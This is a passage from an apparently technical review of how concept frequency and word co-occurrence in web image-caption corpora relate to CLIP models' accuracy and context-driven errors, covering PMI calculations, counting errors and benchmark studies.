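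Qu and Xie use the PMI formula from earlier, but they add 1 to every pair count and 10,000 to every word count so that words that never occur together don't get a PMI of minus infinity. This smoothing affects how to read the results. Suppose two words each occur 10,000 times but never in the same caption. If they were independent, we would expect only about 0.24 captions with both, so the lack of any means little, and the smoothed PMI is almost exactly the value for independent words. If both words occur a million times, we would expect about 2,400 such captions, and the smoothed PMI is 7.8 below that value. Both results seem sensible. But smoothing also lowers the PMI of two words near the cut-off that do often occur together, by up to ln 4 (about 1.4), while it hardly affects very common words.

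The other detail is what they divide by. Instead of the total number of captions, $N$, Qu and Xie's published formulas divide word counts by the size of the vocabulary, $V$, and pair counts by the number of possible pairs, $V(V-1)/2$. Let $n_a$ and $n_b$ be the numbers of captions that contain each word, and $n_{ab}$ the number that contain both. Without smoothing, the published version is

$$\ln\frac{n_{ab}\,/\,\tfrac{1}{2}V(V-1)}{(n_a/V)(n_b/V)}=\ln\frac{n_{ab}}{n_a n_b}+\ln\frac{2V}{V-1}$$

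and the standard version is

$$\ln\frac{n_{ab}/N}{(n_a/N)(n_b/N)}=\ln\frac{n_{ab}}{n_a n_b}+\ln N$$

With 413 million captions, $\ln N$ is 19.8 and the last term of the published version is 0.7, so every published PMI is about 19.1 too low. The shift is the same for every pair, so it doesn't change rankings, correlations, or the difference between two words' PMIs with the same cue. But an independent pair has a published PMI of about −19.1 instead of zero.

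Given this shift, and ignoring the smoothing, Qu and Xie's examples "breakfast" and "banana" (PMI −17.9) occur together three to four times as often as chance predicts, and "muffin" and "rifle" (−23.0) about a fiftieth as often. "Club" and "beach" (−19.7) are one of their examples of a high PMI. That PMI is high compared with other pairs, but the two words occur together slightly less often than chance predicts. The shift also depends on the size of the corpus. The same formulas would put independence at about −15.6 in CC-12M, so PMIs from the two corpora can't be compared directly.

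### Which way the errors push

Two numbers determine how far off a count is. Precision is the share of the counted pairs that really contain the concept, and recall is the share of the pairs containing the concept that the search finds. From these definitions,

$$\text{count}=\text{true number}\times\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

For example, a search with 85% precision and 50% recall gives a count that is 59% of the true number. In practice, this percentage varies from concept to concept, so comparing their counts can be misleading. If it were the same for every concept, comparisons would still work.

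Ambiguous words lower precision, which raises caption counts. Udandarao and colleagues give examples such as "watch", "fly", "bridge", "face" and "wave", and note that ambiguous words are especially common among the most frequent concepts. Precision also depends on who wrote the captions. When Kamath and colleagues searched for counting words, nearly all the hits in COCO were genuine (10.4 of the 10.8 percentage points), but only about a fifth were in LAION-2B. COCO's captions come from people whose job was to describe the picture. A precision figure from one corpus therefore may not hold in another.

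Searches that miss synonyms undercount concepts, sometimes by a lot. Parashar and colleagues found "ATM" ten times as often in LAION as "cash machine", ImageNet's name for the same thing. A search for "cash machine" alone would miss about 90% of the captions that use either term. Broad concepts have a similar problem, since a caption that says only "golden retriever" doesn't count towards "dog" unless the search includes breed names.

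A caption search also misses whatever the captions leave out. *Synthetic Captions for Open-Vocabulary Zero-Shot Segmentation* (2025) found, on average, 20 times as many of the tracked concepts in model-written captions as in raw captions. Some of the extra concepts may be wrong, but the difference is large enough that many could be real omissions from the raw captions.

The tagger can miss concepts that are in an image or report ones that aren't. Udandarao and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and chose 0.7 because they preferred missing some real examples to counting false ones. Their image and matched counts are therefore probably too low for many concepts. The 290 rarest concepts they selected from LAION-400M have a median count of 97.5 and include the ladle and the Scottish terrier, which are presumably far more common on the web. Models trained on LAION-400M recognise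 concepts with a count of zero about as well as those with counts of 1 to 10, which suggests that the search missed many of the zero-count concepts. Udandarao and colleagues therefore leave zero-count concepts out of their main analysis.

Repeated captions raise concept counts. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that captions occurring more than once made up 5.82% of a sample from LAION-400M. "Patent Drawing" occurred 10,027 times and "Throw Pillow" 3,246 times. The sample started with 20 million pairs, so the full corpus may contain "Patent Drawing" some 200,000 times. A stock phrase like this can give two words a high PMI. Counting the repeats isn't exactly an error, because the model trained on them too, but it presumably learns less from the ten-thousandth "Patent Drawing" than from a new caption.

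Dead links have the opposite effect on image counts. Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining*, tried to download part of DataComp, another public collection of web images, and by September 2024 could get only 79% of that part. Anyone who counts images today will therefore find fewer than a model was trained on years ago, while counting captions from the full list includes pairs whose images may already have gone before training. Dead links may also distort comparisons between concepts, because some pages, such as those for sold-out products, may disappear faster than encyclopedia pages. If links died at random, every count would fall by the same 21% and comparisons wouldn't be affected.

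PMI is less sensitive to some of these errors. If a search finds half of all camels and half of all deserts, and its misses are independent, it finds a quarter of the pairs that contain both. The expected number also falls to a quarter, so the PMI stays the same. But caption writers' omissions are not independent. In the earlier example, they mention the desert less often when the image shows a camel than when it shows a cow.

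### How often captions and images disagree

Udandarao and colleagues used their two searches to estimate how often a caption has nothing to do with its image. They called a pair misaligned if the caption search and the image search had none of the 4,029 concepts in common. They then manually checked 200 random pairs from each corpus to judge whether the caption was irrelevant.

| Corpus | No tracked concept in common | Irrelevant caption, human check |
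|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 5.31% | 7.0% |
| CC-3M | 16.81% | 18.0% |
| CC-12M | 17.25% | 14.5% |
| YFCC-15M | 36.48% | 40.5% |

With 200 pairs, the human figures have a margin of error of roughly 4 to 7 percentage points, so all four are consistent with the automatic ones. YFCC-15M does worst, probably because nobody filtered its captions for quality and Flickr users often describe the occasion instead of the picture. LAION-400M does best, which makes sense because its makers kept only pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored as matching.

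These figures don't give the error rate for any particular concept, because a pair counts as aligned if the caption and image share just one concept. For example, a photo of a golfer captioned "Tiger Woods and another man" counts as aligned because "man" is in both the caption and the image, even though the caption count for "tiger" is wrong. The human check compares only totals, so it doesn't show whether the software and the readers flagged the same pairs as misaligned.

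### Using one corpus to stand in for another

Nobody outside OpenAI can count concepts in its training data, so it would help if all web corpora contained roughly the same things. Udandarao and colleagues calculated how strongly the concept frequencies in their corpora correlate:

| | CC-12M | YFCC-15M | LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| CC-12M | | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| YFCC-15M | | | 0.76 |

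These correlations are high, given that the corpora differ in size by a factor of more than 100 and come from different sources. Parashar and colleagues had compared LAION counts with the accuracy of models trained on other data, including OpenAI's models, and Udandarao and colleagues argue that the correlations explain why such comparisons work. Statistics for word pairs may also carry over between corpora. Qu and Xie found that LAION's PMIs had nearly the same relationship with accuracy in a language model that used OpenAI's CLIP as in one that used a CLIP trained on LAION.

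This supports using LAION for average trends over many concepts, but it doesn't make the count for any single concept reliable. The correlations with LAION range from 0.63 to 0.76, which correspond to only about 40% to 58% of the variation in frequency. The table also covers only single concepts. Pair counts are much smaller and noisier, so I expect them to agree less.

OpenAI's data also differs from LAION because OpenAI capped each search query at 20,000 pairs. Concepts still differ widely in frequency under such a cap, as Parashar and colleagues found from the figures for MetaCLIP, which copied the method. In MetaCLIP, the average query has about 1,200 pairs, and over half have fewer than 50. Synonyms such as "sneaker" and "running shoes" can each have their own 20,000. Many concepts also arrive through queries for something else. Udandarao and colleagues give the example of woodpeckers,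 which tend to appear with trees. So concepts that are rare in LAION are probably rare in OpenAI's data as well, but LAION is a worse guide to the frequency of common concepts.

### Newer ways to count

The theory requires counts of words in captions together with things visible in images, and data released since 2025 makes these easier to get. Ghosh and colleagues published DataConcept, a set of 128 million image-caption pairs from the web with a list of the concepts in each image. They started with 19,261 candidate concepts and ended up with 12,253. RAM++ tags each image with the concepts it gives a probability of at least 0.75, and a second model, GroundingDINO, then draws a box around each one it detects. They added the second model partly because RAM++'s probabilities can be unreliable across so many concepts. If so, the 0.7 threshold in the earlier study may have been strict for some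 concepts and lenient for others.

Each record in DataConcept contains the original caption and the concepts detected in the image, so one could count how often captions that mention "camel" appear with images that show sand dunes. Ghosh and colleagues also trained CLIP models on this data, so the counts and the models can come from the same pairs. However, they built DataConcept to choose better training batches, and bounding boxes suit objects better than backgrounds, so a desert that fills the whole frame may be harder to detect than a camel.

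*LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) balances a set of 85 million images with a method that takes less compute. A MetaCLIP model compares each image with a list of concepts and assigns it the closest few. This is fine for balancing, but the resulting counts would be a poor basis for predicting CLIP's shortcuts, because a cow in a desert would be counted as a camel if the model mistook it for one.

*CAPTOR* (November 2026) cuts images into small patches and groups similar ones into clusters, without naming what they show. For each word, it counts which clusters appear in the images whose captions contain the word. To find out what chance alone would produce, it shuffles the captions among the images and counts again, which corrects for how rare the word is. Since the clusters need no names, this count might pick up cues that no concept list includes, such as a watermark. But the corpus has only 15,000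 captioned images, and just 34 of the captions mention a handbag, so counts for rarer things would need a much larger corpus.

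## Does a concept's frequency predict accuracy on it?

A concept's frequency predicts accuracy on average. Udandarao and colleagues found that accuracy rises with frequency in every CLIP model they tested. But many concepts don't follow this trend, and rare concepts are often hard for reasons unrelated to their rarity.

### The log-linear trend

The study covers ten CLIP models, two or three trained on each of CC-3M, CC-12M, YFCC-15M and LAION-400M, and counts concepts in each model's own training data. On the 17 classification tests, a concept's score is the share of its test images that the model labels correctly. In the 2 retrieval tests, the model has to find the image for a caption or the caption for an image, and the main score is how often the right image is among its top ten. Udandarao and colleagues put concepts with similar matched counts into bins, dropped bins with very few concepts,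 and averaged the scores in each remaining bin.

Plotted against the logarithm of the count, the averages lie close to a straight line:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_{10}n$$

Here $n$ is the matched count and $b$ is the number of points that accuracy rises for each tenfold increase. The line also appeared with caption counts alone, with image counts alone, with three styles of prompt, and for models trained with two modified versions of CLIP's method. These are some of the averages for classification, in percent:

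| Matched count | CC-3M, ViT-B/16 | CC-12M, ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M, ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 | 16.5 | 51.8 | 60.4 |
| 1–10 | 12.0 | 25.6 | 52.1 | 58.9 |
| 10–100 | 17.2 | 32.1 | 57.1 | 62.4 |
| 100–1,000 | 27.5 | 45.7 | 61.3 | 67.6 |
| 1,000–10,000 | 39.2 | 57.1 | 70.7 | 76.7 |

ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 are model designs, and ViT-L/14 has almost three times as many parameters. ViT-L/14's accuracy rises from 58.9% to 76.7% over three tenfold increases in a concept's pairs, or about 6 points per increase. The individual gains are 3.6, 5.2 and 9.0 points, so the straight line is only approximate. The "exponential data" in the study's title refers to this need for ten times as many pairs for each similar gain in accuracy. To gain 6 points, a concept with 100 pairs would need 900 more, and one with 10,000 pairs would need 90,000 more.

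This calculation assumes that the trend across concepts also holds when a single concept gets more examples. The table can't show whether that is true, so finding out what 900 extra pictures of a snake would do requires retraining a model with them.

A concept's count means little without the size of the corpus. Concepts with 100 to 1,000 matched pairs score 27.5% in the CC-3M model and 61.3% in the LAION model of the same design. LAION concepts for which the search found no pairs score higher (51.8%) than CC-3M concepts with thousands of pairs (39.2%). The concepts in each row of the table differ between corpora, but this should favour CC-3M, because anything that appears hundreds of times in such a small corpus is probably common on the web. The LAION model learned from about 125 times as many pairs, and much of what it learned about other things evidently carries over to these concepts.

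### Why "unseen" concepts score 60%

The search probably missed most of the concepts in the top row. If they had been absent from the LAION models' training data, 60% accuracy would be remarkable and would undermine the study's title.

Some class names almost never appear in full in captions. One test has car classes such as "Audi S6 Sedan 2011". A caption counts only if it contains all four words, but someone selling the car might just write "Audi S6". Parashar and colleagues had to accept partial matches to retrieve more car images. Yet a small model trained on LAION-400M gets 79% of that test right.

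In CC-3M, accuracy is clearly lower on concepts with a count of zero than on those with 1 to 10 pairs. Many concepts must be truly absent from a corpus that small.

CLIP can score well above zero even on a concept that is truly absent from its training data. The name "black rosy finch" identifies the bird as a finch, even if no caption contained the whole name. Some tests also have few classes, such as one on satellite images that has only ten, so guessing scores 10%.

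Wen and colleagues found 29 ImageNet classes that appeared in fewer than ten YFCC-15M captions, even though their search accepted synonyms and ignored word order to miss as few captions as possible. A CLIP model trained on this dataset classified at least half the images correctly in 12 of these classes. For the six classes with a single caption, accuracy was 82%, 72%, 44%, 22%, 6% and 0%. Two dog breeds appeared in no captions, yet the model recognised 48% of the kuvaszes and 20% of the Dandie Dinmont terriers, while random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. The search may have missed a few captions, but hardly enough to make these breeds common.

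### Controls for similar images and for the web's mix of concepts

Frequency might predict accuracy only because common concepts are more likely to have training images that are near-copies of test images. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues started with LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without duplicates, and removed the 50 million images most similar to test images. A model trained on the remaining 150 million was much less accurate overall, but its accuracy on a concept still rose with the logarithm of the concept's count. They measured similarity only to ImageNet's test photographs, so the control is less convincing for the other 18 tests.

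Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) introduced the removal method in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They studied tests such as ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of ImageNet's classes. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches with no close match in LAION and up to 69% of those with near-duplicates there. This correlation could mean that CLIP does well on sketches mainly because it was trained on nearly identical ones.

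Their next experiment showed that the correlation between similarity and accuracy greatly exaggerated how much CLIP depended on the training images closest to the test sketches. They added ImageNet's training photographs to LAION-200M, then removed every image that resembled a test sketch more closely than any of those photographs did. After retraining without these 8.3 million images, 4% of the total, accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on photographs, would be expected to reach about 14%. Similar images do matter, because removing 50 million or more of them lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number at random. The correlation between frequency and accuracy could be misleading in the same way.

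Web corpora also have a similar mix of concepts, so rare concepts may share some other difficulty that appears in every corpus. Udandarao and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with SynthCI-30M, a corpus of 30 million computer-generated images and captions with a deliberately different mix, and the trend remained. This is probably their best evidence that the count itself matters. However, they also found that several image generators draw many rare concepts wrongly, and a CLIP model trained on such pictures would learn the mistakes.

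The trend bends downwards for concepts with more than about 10,000 pairs in CC-3M and CC-12M, and scores vary more at these counts. Udandarao and colleagues attribute the dip to many very common words being ambiguous and tending to name broad categories. For example, accuracy on "dog" depends on which of many breeds the test shows. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by leaving out the ambiguous words and checking whether the dip disappears.

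### Rare concepts, or just difficult ones?

The study also introduced a test called "Let It Wag!", with 130,000 photographs of the 290 rare concepts from LAION-400M, among them Cassin's finch, the wormsnake, the Airbus A310 and eggnog. To limit overlap with training data, Udandarao and colleagues searched only for images from after January 2023, and they checked the labels by hand. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on it than on ImageNet. Here are some of the results:

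| Training data | Model | ImageNet | Let It Wag! | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | ViT-L/14 | 75.5% | 45.3% | 30.2 |
| LAION-400M | ViT-L/14 | 72.7% | 46.6% | 26.2 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-L/14 | 75.3% | 51.0% | 24.2 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-bigG/14 | 80.1% | 63.5% | 16.6 |
| CommonPool | ViT-L/14 | 76.4% | 47.0% | 29.4 |
| DataComp-DFN | ViT-B/16 | 76.2% | 56.6% | 19.7 |
| DataComp-DFN | ViT-H/14 | 83.4% | 71.9% | 11.5 |

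The paper's text puts the shortfall at up to 20 points, but its full results include gaps of up to 37.

Larger models have smaller gaps. Among the higher-capacity models, each extra point on ImageNet goes with about 1.58 extra points on the rare concepts. This may be partly because the best models have little room left to improve on ImageNet, where some labels are ambiguous. The choice of training data also seems to matter. The models trained on CommonPool and DataComp-DFN, two different selections of web data, score 76.4% and 76.2% on ImageNet, but the DataComp-DFN model is almost 10 points better on rare concepts, despite being smaller.

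But "Let It Wag!" can't show that rarity causes the errors. Many of its classes are bird species or aircraft models, and most people would find it hard to tell an A310 from an A300 however many pictures they had seen. A fair comparison would need a second set of classes that are just as similar to each other but common.

Common words can also be easier for reasons other than frequency. Kamath and colleagues point out that very frequent caption words such as "black" tend to describe something directly visible in the image.

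The closest thing to a fair comparison is to look within a single test, where all the classes are of the same kind. Parashar and colleagues compared the rarest fifth of the classes in each of nine tests with the rest, using caption counts and a small model (ViT-B/32) trained on LAION-400M. These are the results for eight of them:

| Test | Rarest fifth | Other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
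| Bird species | 40.1% | 69.1% | −29.0 |
| Flowers | 50.6% | 70.0% | −19.4 |
| Aircraft | 8.4% | 18.9% | −10.5 |
| ImageNet | 55.2% | 64.8% | −9.6 |
| Cars | 72.9% | 81.1% | −8.2 |
| Pets | 83.5% | 87.4% | −3.9 |
| Textures | 55.2% | 54.3% | +0.9 |
| Food | 82.5% | 80.4% | +2.1 |

(The ninth test is the one on satellite images, where the rarest fifth is just two classes.)

Every class in the bird test is a species, and CLIP is still far less accurate on the rare ones, so the trend isn't just a difference between broad and narrow categories. However, rare birds may have more look-alikes than common ones. Textures don't follow the trend, which Parashar and colleagues attribute to overlapping labels such as "dotted" and "polka dotted". Food doesn't follow it either, and they don't explain why. Perhaps even the rarest dishes in that test are common enough on the web for CLIP to learn them.

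Wen and colleagues also found a stronger link with frequency for birds, flowers and satellite images than in most other tests. They suggest such images may be too rare on the web, or too different from other images, for a model to make up for missing examples with what it learned elsewhere.

CLIP-type models have become much better at identifying birds. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports 57.2% accuracy for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on the same set of 200 species and 88.8% for a ViT-H/14 model of the DFN family, using only the species names as prompts. The second result shows that a CLIP-type model can tell most of these birds apart, so their difficulty did not set a fixed limit on accuracy. It is less clear whether models now identify the rare species as well as the common ones, because accuracy on the rarest fifth could be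 as low as 44% with an average of 88.8%.

### From averages to single concepts

The trend also appears in newer work. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) repeats the analysis with new models trained on LAION-400M. It sorts ImageNet's 1,000 classes by caption count into 25 bins of 40, and average accuracy again rises roughly with the logarithm of the count, although some common classes score low. Showing the models rare concepts more often during training raised accuracy on them. LAION-400M is an old corpus, however, and the training data of many recent models, such as SigLIP, is private, so outsiders can't run the same test on them. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) uses word frequency in books as a substitute for training counts, and links it to how well Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL,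 which can label images but are not CLIP models, recognise each emotion.

Averaging over bins makes the relationship look much tighter than it is for single concepts. Suppose that accuracy rises by 6 points for each tenfold increase in frequency, and that the standard deviation of frequency across concepts is one factor of ten. Suppose also that individual concepts scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 25 points. (The 6 is close to the LAION figures above, and the 25 is invented.) Across single concepts, the correlation between accuracy and log frequency is then

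$$\frac{6}{\sqrt{6^2+25^2}}\approx 0.23$$

so frequency explains about 5% of the variation. Averaging over 40 concepts divides the scatter by $\sqrt{40}$, to about 4 points, and the correlation across bins is

$$\frac{6}{\sqrt{6^2+25^2/40}}\approx 0.84$$

which corresponds to about 70% of the variation. The same data thus gives a weak or a strong correlation depending on whether one averages first. Both are correct, but a forecast for a particular concept has to rely on the weak one.

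Real models seem to behave like this. Wen and colleagues compared each ImageNet class's caption count with the accuracy of 41 public CLIP-type models on that class, and found only a weak correlation. The correlation was weaker for models trained on more data, and weaker for CLIP-type models than for ordinary classifiers trained on labels. When they binned the same kind of results by frequency, average accuracy rose with frequency, but accuracy varied widely within each bin. So the two studies mostly describe the same pattern in different ways, although they seem to disagree about whether frequency matters.

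Counts may be more useful for single images that contain several objects. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) adapts Udandarao and colleagues' method to predict performance on individual test samples instead of whole concepts, and finds a consistent trend across CLIP models of different sizes. The test images show combinations of objects that never occur together in the training data, so the question is partly about pairs of objects.

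### Cash machines and ATMs

Parashar and colleagues found more than ten ImageNet classes on which CLIP's accuracy is below 10%, even though its average is between 60% and 80%. One is the night snake, which is among the rarest ImageNet classes in LAION. GPT-4V didn't recognise it either.

For some classes, a simple remedy is to use a different name in the prompt, such as the far more common "ATM" instead of "cash machine". This was done for every class that had a more common synonym in LAION's captions, but any synonym that the text encoder placed closer to another class was dropped. For example, "big cat" is a name for a tiger but might draw in pictures of tabby cats.

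With a small model trained on LAION-400M, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 76.6% on flowers, from 54.5% to 59.9% on textures, and from 79.2% to 82.7% on cars. It rose only from 62.9% to 63.6% on ImageNet and hardly changed on birds and food.

Changing only a concept's name gives better evidence about cause than the trend across concepts, because the images and the model stay the same. The model could already recognise pictures of cash machines, but it had linked them less strongly with the words "cash machine" than with a more common name. A model can therefore seem not to know a rare thing when the thing is familiar and only its link to a rare name is weak. Counting only images, or combining the counts for all synonyms, would not reveal this.

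The swap doesn't fully isolate frequency, though, because the more common name is often also clearer. For example, "thorn apple" is a less common name for the flower "datura". When Parashar and colleagues asked an image generator for a thorn apple, it drew an apple with thorns. "Datura" would avoid that misunderstanding even if it were rare. Removing synonyms that resemble other classes also favours clear names. A better test would compare synonyms that are equally clear but differ in frequency.

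Rare names also don't explain most of CLIP's lower accuracy on rare concepts. On ImageNet, swapping in more common names narrowed the accuracy gap between the rarest fifth of classes and the rest only from 9.6 points to 9.2. On birds, where the gap is largest, it narrowed from 29.0 to 28.7. Many classes don't have a more common name, so the swap leaves them unchanged and can't show how much a more common name would have helped.

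Replacing a rare name with a description is unlikely to help much, because CLIP gets surprisingly little from descriptions. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) used prompts that combine a class name with features suggested by a language model. Deleting the name while keeping the features cut ImageNet accuracy from 59.5% to 15.5%. For birds, adding a field-guide description to the name lowered accuracy from 57.2% to 50.1% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and from 88.8% to 84.8% for the stronger DFN model.

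### Which wrong label the model chooses

Predicting a shortcut requires knowing what the model will mistake something for. An unsure model may favour common names, for example by calling a kuvasz a golden retriever. *Generalized Logit Adjustment* (2023) and *Enhancing Zero-Shot Vision Models by Label-Free Prompt Distribution Learning and Bias Correcting* (2024) both start from this idea, and correct zero-shot models for a bias towards classes that were common in training. The usual correction subtracts the logarithm of each class's frequency from its score. If "dog" were ten times as common as "seal", its score would be reduced by ln 10, or about 2.3, more than the score for "seal".

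But the 2024 method infers the supposed frequencies from the model's own answers on unlabelled images, by solving a set of linear equations, rather than counting concepts in the training data. If a model overuses a label for some reason other than its frequency, the method will still treat that label as common. So even if the correction improves accuracy, this doesn't show that common names attract the errors.

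In the 41 models that Wen and colleagues examined, how often a model chose a class had little to do with how often that class appeared in the training data, as the theory predicts for an ideal CLIP model. The same was true on a newer version of ImageNet's test.

*Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* (2022) shows that CLIP predicts some ImageNet classes much more often than others, although the test has the same number of images per class. Comparing the average image vector of each class shows that the classes CLIP predicts least often are usually ones it confuses with similar classes. This suggests that resemblance between classes causes most of the imbalance.

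The kind of confusion also changes with the amount of training data. Wen and colleagues found that in models trained on 12 to 15 million pairs, the classes with the most errors were hard to separate from almost all others. In models trained on 400 million or more, such classes were confused with only a few close neighbours. Some of these mix-ups can't be fixed because ImageNet, for example, has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses". For the rest, the most likely wrong label is a near neighbour in the model's vector space. Concept frequency doesn't identify that neighbour, and finding it requires the trained model's vectors, which aren't available to a forecast made from the training data alone.

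## What happens when familiar objects appear in unusual company

If CLIP uses a desert as evidence for "camel", it should recognise camels less well elsewhere. Two studies from 2025 tested this kind of prediction against counts from the models' training data, and they seem to disagree. Qu and Xie found that CLIP recognises an object less often when it appears with something that captions rarely mention alongside it. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues found that CLIP handles combinations of objects almost as well when the objects never occurred together in its training data as when they did.

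### A muffin on a rifle

Photographs of very unusual combinations are hard to find, so Qu and Xie had software make them. They started with pairs of words from LAION-400M's captions in which one word names an ImageNet class and the other, the "accessory", doesn't. They removed accessories that are hard to picture, such as "success", and sampled 200,000 pairs across the range of PMI, including pairs that never share a caption. Each pair then went through three steps:

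1. The language model Llama 3.1 wrote a one-sentence caption with both things as the focus of the image.
2. The image generator Flux.1-dev drew the caption.
3. CLIP picked one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for the picture.

One low-PMI caption describes a blueberry muffin on the stock of a vintage rifle, while a high-PMI caption describes a banana on a stack of breakfast pancakes.

A small CLIP model (ViT-B/32) trained on LAION-400M was 14 points more accurate on the 5% of pictures with the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. As with concept frequency, this must come from averaging over many pictures, and the link is much weaker for single ones. If PMI is roughly normally distributed, the top and bottom 5% lie about 4.1 standard deviations apart on average, and single answers have a standard deviation of nearly 50 points. The correlation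 for single pictures is then about

$$\frac{14/4.1}{50}\approx 0.07$$

So PMI predicts average accuracy very well, but is almost useless for guessing whether CLIP will get a particular picture right.

The rest of the scene matters too. When Qu and Xie averaged the PMI over all the word pairs in each caption, the gap grew to 18 points and the correlation to 0.99. In one of their examples, CLIP labelled a nautilus shell on a corral fence "night snake". The caption specified a moonlit landscape, so the darkness may have contributed more to this error than the fence did.

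Larger models did only slightly better. Across four models trained on the same data, the gap shrank from 14.8 points in the smallest to 13.4 in the largest.

In a second experiment, Qu and Xie pasted a small picture of an accessory into real ImageNet photographs, at a random position and no more than 10% of the photograph's size. They chose accessories with a range of PMIs for every class, so that easy classes were less likely to be concentrated at high or low PMI. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.75, and the accuracy gap was 10 points.

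The gap doesn't show whether odd accessories lower accuracy or familiar ones raise it. A dog collar pasted next to a spaniel is extra evidence for a dog, and could raise accuracy above that for the original photograph. Qu and Xie mostly describe the effect as harm from low PMI. Pasting in something neutral, such as a grey square, would help separate the two effects.

They also trained the CLIP model further on ImageNet photographs with accessories pasted in. On new pasted images, the gap shrank from 10 points to 1, but on the generated pictures, this training weakened the link with PMI barely more than training on unedited photographs did. Perhaps the model had learned to ignore small cut-outs with sharp edges, which the generated pictures don't contain.

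### Which rival gains from the butter?

In another example, CLIP answers "joystick" for an image of melted butter dripping onto a music speaker. The published PMI, corrected for the constant shift described earlier, implies that "butter" and "speaker" appear in the same caption about a hundredth as often as chance predicts. This may be partly because "speaker" also means a person giving a talk. The rarity of the pair doesn't obviously explain why CLIP chose "joystick" in particular.

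In an ideal CLIP model, a cue shifts the preference between two names according to the difference between their PMIs with that cue. Suppose that butter has a PMI of −2 with "speaker", −2 with "joystick" and +2 with "toaster" (invented numbers, where zero means independence). The butter then favours "toaster" over "speaker" by $e^4$, or about 55 to 1, but it doesn't favour "joystick" over "speaker" because their PMIs are equal.

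Qu and Xie's predictor uses only the PMI with the correct class, so it can predict that a speaker with butter is harder to recognise, but not what CLIP will mistake it for. One could use the same table of PMIs to find the class that gains most from each accessory, and check whether CLIP's wrong answers are that class. That would come much closer to forecasting a shortcut, though the prediction would probably fail in the joystick example.

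### Could the pictures be at fault?

Flux was also trained on pictures and captions, which probably included few muffins on rifles. If it draws unusual pairs badly, CLIP's accuracy will fall as PMI falls for reasons unrelated to CLIP's own training. Qu and Xie found the pictures realistic even at low PMI, but they list this possible problem as a limitation. The limitation is serious because Udandarao and colleagues found that several image generators draw many rare concepts wrongly.

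Llama's captions could confound the comparison even if Flux drew everything perfectly. The caption that pairs a music speaker with butter describes a vintage speaker with a carved wooden casing, while the caption for a high-PMI pair, "cable" and "music speaker", describes a sleek modern one. CLIP might find the carved speaker harder to recognise even without the butter.

The pasted images avoid most of this problem because the main object, such as a speaker, comes from a real photograph and stays the same whatever the researchers paste next to it. Flux drew only the accessory, so a bad drawing might affect CLIP's prediction but can't distort the main object. Despite its lower correlation, the 10-point gap is therefore better evidence of a context effect than the 14-point gap.

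*Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a replication. It sorts ordinary photographs from COCO by how typical an object's companions are, using a version of PMI rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. A toaster with a microwave is typical, a toaster with a car is not, and a toaster with a giraffe never occurs in COCO's training photographs. The paper then compares how well models detect objects among their most and least typical companions. It scores them by mean average precision, which is 100 if every image with the object scores higher than every image without it.

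| Test | Model | Typical minus atypical |
|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 9.5 |
| COCO photographs | LAION-2B, ViT-B/16 | 11.0 |
| Generated scenes | OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 10.8 |
| Generated scenes | LAION-2B, ViT-B/16 | 14.7 |
| Generated scenes | LAION-2B, ViT-B/32 | 16.5 |
| Generated scenes | LAION-2B, ViT-H/14 | 11.0 |

An image generator can't have caused the gap on photographs. But there were only 465 typical and 389 atypical photographs, so the difference between 9.5 and 11.0 may be noise. A toaster in a picture of a car may also be smaller or half hidden. The generated scenes address that problem, because their captions specify that every object is fully visible, and software discarded any scene in which it couldn't detect them all.

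To test the drawings, Gairola and colleagues asked people to name everything they could identify in 100 scenes with a single object and 100 scenes with objects that never occur together in COCO. People found 98.3% of the main objects in the first set and 97.3% in the second. DINOv3, an image model trained without captions and then fine-tuned on COCO, fell from 98% on the first set to 67% on the second. So a model can fail on unusual scenes that people recognize easily. CLIP wasn't part of this comparison, and the scenes came from an early version of the test, drawn by Stable Diffusion 3.5. Nobody has run the same check with people on the 200,000 pictures drawn by Flux. If people also did, say, 5 points worse at low PMI, that would leave only about 9 of the 14 points to explain.

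DINOv3 also shows that a context effect doesn't require captions. With its pretrained part unchanged and only a simple classifier trained on COCO's labels, it had a gap of 8.6 points on the photographs, measured on a different scale from CLIP's. Gairola and colleagues counted co-occurrence in COCO, not in the CLIP models' training data, so their results confirm that CLIP is sensitive to unusual combinations of objects but don't show that counts from its own training data predict where that sensitivity appears.

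Training on images with pasted objects also helped unevenly in this study. Fine-tuning DINOv3 on them changed its gap from 22.2 points to −0.7 on generated scenes, but only from 5.5 to 4.1 on photographs.

### Combinations missing from the training data

Wiedemer and colleagues used only photographs, from two retrieval tests, Flickr-1K and COCO-5K, in which a model has to find the photograph for a caption or the caption for a photograph. Their concepts were 945 nouns from the captions. They used matched counts, which include an object only when it is in both the caption and the image.

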